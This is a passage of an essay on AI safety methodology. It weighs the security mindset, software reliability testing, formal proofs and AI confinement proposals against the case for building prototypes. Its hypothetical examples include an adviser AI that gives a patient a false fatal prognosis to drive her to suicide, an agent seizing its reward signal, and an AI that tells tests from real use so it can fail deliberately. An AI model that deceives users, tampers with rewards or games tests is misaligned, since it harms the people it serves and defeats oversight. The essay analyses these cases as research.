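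In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued that people should stop developing AI because they are "very, very far" from understanding it even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his pile. That is a fair reply to somebody who promises that the next system will be safe. But at the end of the supplement, they predict that if people continue, they will at some unknown point run into something far worse than an irradiated Chicago. They make this prediction without measurements like those Fermi had taken of earlier piles, which let him predict what would happen at the 57th layer.

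## The comparison with computer security and safety-critical software

Fermi could predict what his 57th layer would do partly because uranium does not adapt to get around a safety rod. People who design locks, passwords and ciphers have to allow for thieves and hackers who look for ways around them. In 2013 MIRI looked for this habit of anticipating adversaries in researchers it might hire. Muehlhauser also compared AGI with the software that flies aircraft, whose engineers have to find their mistakes before they cause a crash. Both comparisons seem to favour careful thought before building, but people who work in computer security also spend much of their time breaking into existing systems, so those who favour building prototypes can use the security comparison too.

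### The security mindset

The term "security mindset" comes from *The Security Mindset* (2008), an essay by the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier. He once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card to send to the company for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post. Schneier was more interested to learn that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he gave it. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

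Schneier wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, whereas people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. Some of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. One explained that an engineer might choose a weaker bolt so that it breaks under stress and the expensive casting survives. Another suggested a better distinction, that engineers mostly consider failures nobody intends, such as those caused by floods and lightning strikes, while security specialists consider failures caused by an intelligent opponent. The same reader thought the engineer's advice was often more useful in practice, because accidents can be far more common than attacks.

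An intelligent opponent makes a designer's job harder. *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's later writing, explains that a bridge engineer has to find one design that stays up, whereas a cipher designer has to find one that will survive every attack its opponents can think of. The failure of all attacks so far does not prove that the next will fail. An AGI might present the cipher designer's problem even if it meant no harm, because it would search for whatever best satisfied its goal and might find something its designers had overlooked.

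### The text-only adviser

In July 2013 Muehlhauser gave an example of such a search in MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. Somebody proposes an AI that is very good at prediction and can only write answers. When people give it a goal, it writes the text it predicts will lead to that goal being achieved. This sounds safe because people can ignore what they read.

Viliam Bur, a commenter, described how it could go wrong. A patient asks the AI for the cheapest way to get rid of her disease. It answers that she will soon die, that nothing can prevent this, and that the report is 99.999 percent reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that reading it will lead her to kill herself, which would end the disease at no cost and make an otherwise false report come true.

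Suppose the best legitimate answer is a drug that costs $4,000 and works nine times out of ten. By the AI's standard, the fatal answer is cheaper and more reliable. The designers could add a rule that the patient must still be alive a year later, but then the AI might recommend a cheap treatment that cures her and leaves her blind. They could forbid that too, but they would have to keep adding rules until they had covered everything else she cares about.

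Bur found this failure without a prototype, by looking for a terrible answer that fitted a description of how the AI would choose its answers. This is a counterexample to the claim that people cannot learn anything important about AGI safety without a working system. A weak prototype might have concealed the problem, as with the machine that valued smiling faces. If the prototype could not predict how a patient would react to a false prognosis, its testers might see only sensible advice about drugs.

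The example describes an AI that considers every possible text and cares only about the stated goal, so it does not show how likely a real adviser would be to give the fatal answer. An AI that learned to imitate good doctors might never consider that answer. Muehlhauser also cautioned that it made no sense to be infinitely sceptical of results that might help, and that people had to think in probabilities.

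### What a clean record is worth

The obvious way to estimate a program's probability of failure is to test it. Suppose it passes *n* independent tests that resemble the way people will use it. If it fails each test with probability *p*, the probability of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after *n* tests with no failures, people can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such tests, the program might still fail once in every hundred uses.

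In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to test software that lives depend on. Such software may need a failure rate of around one per billion hours. At that rate, a single system would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before its first failure. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

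Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. Butler and Finelli discuss a program that still failed on 98 percent of its inputs after its programmers removed one bug, but on fewer than one in a thousand after they removed six. They extended this trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program safe enough for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Programmers tend to find the common bugs first, so each remaining bug takes longer to appear.

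Engineers have also tried having several teams write the same program and using the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Presumably different programmers had trouble with the same parts of the task. People who hope that several AIs will catch each other's mistakes face a similar problem, especially if the AIs learned from the same data.

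Ashmore (2014) was less pessimistic about measuring reliability, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that people can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. AI developers also have an advantage over aircraft engineers because software alone is cheap to copy, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten of the expensive systems they had in mind. A hundred thousand copies of an AI could complete three billion hours of testing in less than three and a half years.

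The need for tests to resemble real use may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the number of hours of testing. At the October 2013 meeting, Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees at all. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them to do "what the guarantee actually says". If he drew a thousand times from the same barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But he thought that an AI's first actions as a superintelligence would come from a different barrel.

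Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would never become capable. Amodei similarly suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make mistakes that rendered them harmless. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe. This seems right, since an agent can adapt well to new situations and still have harmful aims, as a burglar does when he breaks into different houses.

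Tests are weaker still when somebody can cause a failure deliberately. Suppose a programmer leaves a secret ten-digit code in a vault's software, and entering it opens the door. A million random tests have only about one chance in ten thousand of finding the code. The testers will probably report, correctly, that the failure rate is below three in a million, but a thief who knows the code will get in every time. An AI that wanted to misbehave could also cause failures deliberately, particularly if it could tell a test from a real opportunity, as some models already can to some extent.

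### Building safety in from the start

Muehlhauser raised the comparison with autopilot software at the October 2013 meeting and called it "imperfect". When engineers write an autopilot, they choose a structure that lets them guarantee certain limits on its behaviour. They would choose a very different one if they only wanted to solve the problem with the least design effort. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a massive jumble of machine learning and narrow AI programs, which people would not build if they had considered safety from the beginning.

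Yudkowsky never had much hope of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He knew of no technique for making an arbitrary powerful AI Friendly. He conceded that one might be possible, but was not counting on it.

If they were right, the builders could not keep improving an early system and add safety once they understood it. They could still learn from a badly designed prototype, throw it away and start again. Software teams often do this, but it gets harder once a prototype has customers and investors.

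Yudkowsky's claim also applied to fewer parts of an AI than the autopilot comparison suggests. When Amodei asked whether he would put a vision system based on statistical learning into a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky was basically happy to, provided that people understood the learning method and the system made no decisions about what to do. He would also accept valid mathematical proofs from a program he knew little about, as long as it was not a hostile superintelligence that could break out. He wanted the most rigour in the parts that control the AI's actions and let it modify itself, since an error there could change its purpose permanently.

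Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a project they could add it. If they insisted on building safety in from the start, they would need less technical work but would have to persuade many more AI developers to cooperate. On this view, even if safety cannot be added late now, research might change that.

Aviation history also partly supports the case for building prototypes. Pilots flew with mechanical autopilots for decades before anyone wrote one in software, so the programmers already knew a lot about what a safe autopilot should do. Steinhardt objected to a similar comparison with Mars rovers because their engineers could rely on a very restricted environment. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Muehlhauser accepted that a superintelligence would need far more work than a rover, and pointed out that even a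 rover's engineers do not rely on formal proofs alone.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, tried to make designing for safety a field of its own. They called it unethical to do AGI research without careful safety design in advance. They wanted expert boards, like those that review medical experiments, to examine AI projects and to supervise, restrict or ban any that might lead to AGI.

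Yampolskiy and Fox did not think rules could constrain a superintelligence, because it could probably find a way around them. It would have to want to cooperate, and its safety mechanism would have to keep working through thousands of generations of self-improvement. In an interview for MIRI, Yampolskiy distinguished this approach from machine ethics, which he described as an attempt to build an artificial ethicist that passes moral judgement on humanity.

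As a stopgap, Yampolskiy and Fox also treated confining an AI as a computer security problem. One of their proposals was to ask it only "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has two possible cancer cures that seem equally promising, and each would take three years to develop and test. He asks the AI which to try first, and its answer is limited to a single bit. If exactly one cure works, finding it would take four and a half years on average without the AI's help, and three years if the AI always answers correctly. A malicious AI could delay the cure by three years, but it could not invent a harmful one.

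This is a good use of the security mindset. The text-only adviser was dangerous because it could choose any text, whereas the scientist has made sure that he can accept either answer. However, this makes the AI much less useful, since he has to find both cures himself. Yampolskiy and Fox conceded that even this might fail against a superintelligence, because no computer is completely isolated from the physical world.

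Yampolskiy and Fox also supported experiments. They wrote that people needed to develop limited AI systems "to allow direct experimentation with non-minds", with careful attention to the risks. Goertzel could have agreed with this for his video game characters, but probably not for his artificial toddlers.

### The dispute over proofs

Since testing can rarely establish extremely low failure rates, several theorists hoped to use mathematical proof. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro called it the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted every generation of a self-improving AI to give outside examiners a proof that it and any upgrade were safe, but they admitted that nobody yet knew how to prove formally that such an AI would preserve its goals.

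Goertzel doubted that people could prove a practical AGI safe. In the 2010 post that IEET republished, he pointed out that a proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and he asked who would decide whether they were reasonable. These include assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. A proof can also fail because it leaves out physics that is already well known, so the objection doesn't depend only on revisions like Einstein's, which did not make existing bridges unsafe.

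Arbital gives the example of a programmer who proves that his software will answer "Yep" to the correct password and "Nope" to every other. He puts the computer in a fortress with its own generator. But the software compares passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, far too many to try. An attacker who can time the replies needs at most 520 different guesses, 26 for each position, repeated until the timing differences stand out from the noise. The programmer's proof is correct, but it does not cover timing.

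Goertzel's second objection was that nobody can define "safety" or "friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it. His third was that a provably safe design might, like his own GOLEM, need an impossible amount of computing power.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). His main example was an encryption system that Michael Rabin designed in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could break it efficiently could also factor very large numbers efficiently. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that such factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, a possibility that Rabin's theorem did not rule out.

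Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007, cryptographers published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of an important security theorem. Two years later, other researchers showed that the signature was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error. Muehlhauser concluded that, all else being equal, proofs increase confidence but never provide certainty. He also agreed with Goertzel about definitions, and thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than ordinary security because it involved so much philosophy.

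Muehlhauser also gave a partial answer to the objection about computing power. People might not have to verify a whole AGI, because it might have a top layer that controlled the rest and was simple enough for formal proofs. Verification could then take much less computing power, but people would still have to show that a safe top layer was enough to make the whole system safe.

MIRI's post also quotes Yudkowsky's 2005 explanation of why he valued proofs so highly. If a system of logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one in a million chance of ruining its goals. The chance that at least one rewrite ruins them is about 63 percent. Now suppose the AI correctly proves that every rewrite is safe, and there is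 a 1 percent chance that its logic is inconsistent. The risk from faulty logic is then at most 1 percent, however many rewrites it makes. Proof therefore has an advantage over testing each rewrite separately, but it does not help if the definition of "safe" is wrong.

Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message by saying that an AI might work if people proved it correct and "definitely won't work" if they didn't. Only the first claim follows from his examples. Plenty of software works without a proof, and he gave no argument that a Friendly AI couldn't. Goertzel had complained about the same overconfidence in 2010.

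The hope for proofs has lasted. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Omohundro combined the security mindset with proof. They argued that researchers should not resign themselves to treating AGIs as black boxes, but should turn what they find inside into formal descriptions they can reason about. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), Dalrymple set out a similar programme for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Dalrymple expected that people would eventually be able to model mathematically everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on, and use those models in proofs. ARIA moved the programme into a broader area in August 2026.

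A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* explained that proving a program secure against attack is much easier than proving that it doesn't threaten anything else. The second proof would first require someone to list all the ways the program's actions might harm the rest of the world, which is an enormous task. This is Goertzel's objection about defining safety, and nobody has yet overcome it for an AGI.

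### Learning by breaking things

The builders' best reply is that security experts themselves do not trust a design just because someone has thought carefully about it. In a passage that Arbital quotes, Schneier writes that anyone can invent a cipher they cannot break themselves. To show that nobody else can break it either, they have to let the best cryptographers attack it for years. Phil Zimmermann, who later created the email encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought was brilliant. Years afterwards, he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks as a simple code-breaking exercise.

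If ciphers deserve trust because they have survived attacks, a safety theory that nobody has tried on a working AGI deserves little trust. The theorists cannot easily dismiss this argument, because they rely on the same experts. Some weaknesses also become much clearer when people have real machines to attack. Engineers had long known that the timing of a computer's replies could leak secrets, and in 2003 researchers demonstrated such an attack on web servers using SSL, a standard encryption method.

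However, people often attack a cipher on paper. They need its exact specification, but may never need a machine that runs it. Theorists have attacked an AI design in the same way. Marcus Hutter expected that people could train his ideal agent, AIXI, by controlling its reward signal. Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Nobody could have built AIXI to check this, but its definition was precise enough to settle the question.

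Arbital describes how MIRI regularly made such attacks. New researchers had to write a short program that would do something useful on an infinitely powerful computer, and their senior colleagues then argued about what it would really do. Both sides therefore learn from such attacks. The target of an attack does not always have to be a prototype, but it must be definite, which was a problem for the Institute in 2012 because it had no complete design for a Friendly AI.

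Another difference is that cryptographers can break a new cipher in a laboratory without harming anybody, and later attackers will also be human, so years of failed attacks are good evidence that the cipher is secure. Nobody can arrange a trial in which a superintelligence attacks a safety design. Arbital suggests that a security professional asked for an unhackable operating system on which the fate of the world would depend should reply, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." It advises building an AI that does not want to defeat the precautions, and keeping the precautions in case this fails.

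The builders could answer that they would meet many weaker opponents first. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, collected reported failures of AI systems and predicted that failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious. They thought failures of narrow AI were about as serious as those in cybersecurity, but that failures of general AI were fundamentally different. In 2013, Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually worsening disasters that people could plot on neat charts. He did not expect one, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after an AI had suddenly improved itself.

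Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders later argued in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) that AI makes mistakes in "weird" patterns, and that people need new security measures beyond those they developed for human mistakes. For example, a bank may require two employees to approve a large payment because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but two copies of one AI model may well do so. The essay's argument supports the builders, since people learned about these patterns largely by using AI systems. But the difference between human and AI mistakes also suggests that experience with one kind of mind may be a poor guide to another, which is a concern for anyone who plans to learn about a superintelligence from an AI with a toddler's abilities.

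### How much safety is worth its cost

The security mindset helps people find weaknesses but not decide which ones are worth fixing. A bank, for example, could prevent almost every robbery by never opening, which would defeat its purpose. A commenter on Arbital made this objection, writing that a recommendation to adopt the mindset is often a hidden claim about how the burden of extra work compares with the harm from attacks.

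The commenter saw two kinds of problem with existing proposals for controlling AI. Some proposals would probably be useless in practice, for instance because they made an AI a hundred times as expensive to run. Others had flaws that would worry someone with a security mindset but might never matter. The commenter worked mainly on the first kind of problem and thought MIRI's researchers were more interested in the second.

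Suppose a proposal has a 50 percent chance of being too expensive for anyone to use and, independently, a 10 percent chance of containing a subtle but fatal flaw. It then has a 45 percent chance of succeeding. If a year's work could halve either risk, researchers should make the proposal cheaper, which would raise its chance of success to 67.5 percent, while looking for the flaw would raise it only to 47.5 percent. Looking for the flaw would be the better choice if the chance of a fatal flaw were 60 percent, or if the researchers could recover from an unused proposal but not from a flawed one.

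The commenter compared AI safety to early cryptography and thought that people should first find ideas that might work in practice, then become stricter as they understood the options better. Early cryptographers could work in that order because a broken cipher did not prevent them from designing another. Whether AI researchers can safely do the same depends on how much warning they will have before a mistake becomes irreversible. The commenter thought that most arguments for focusing on subtle flaws first relied on predictions of a fast takeoff, and found those predictions "pretty implausible".
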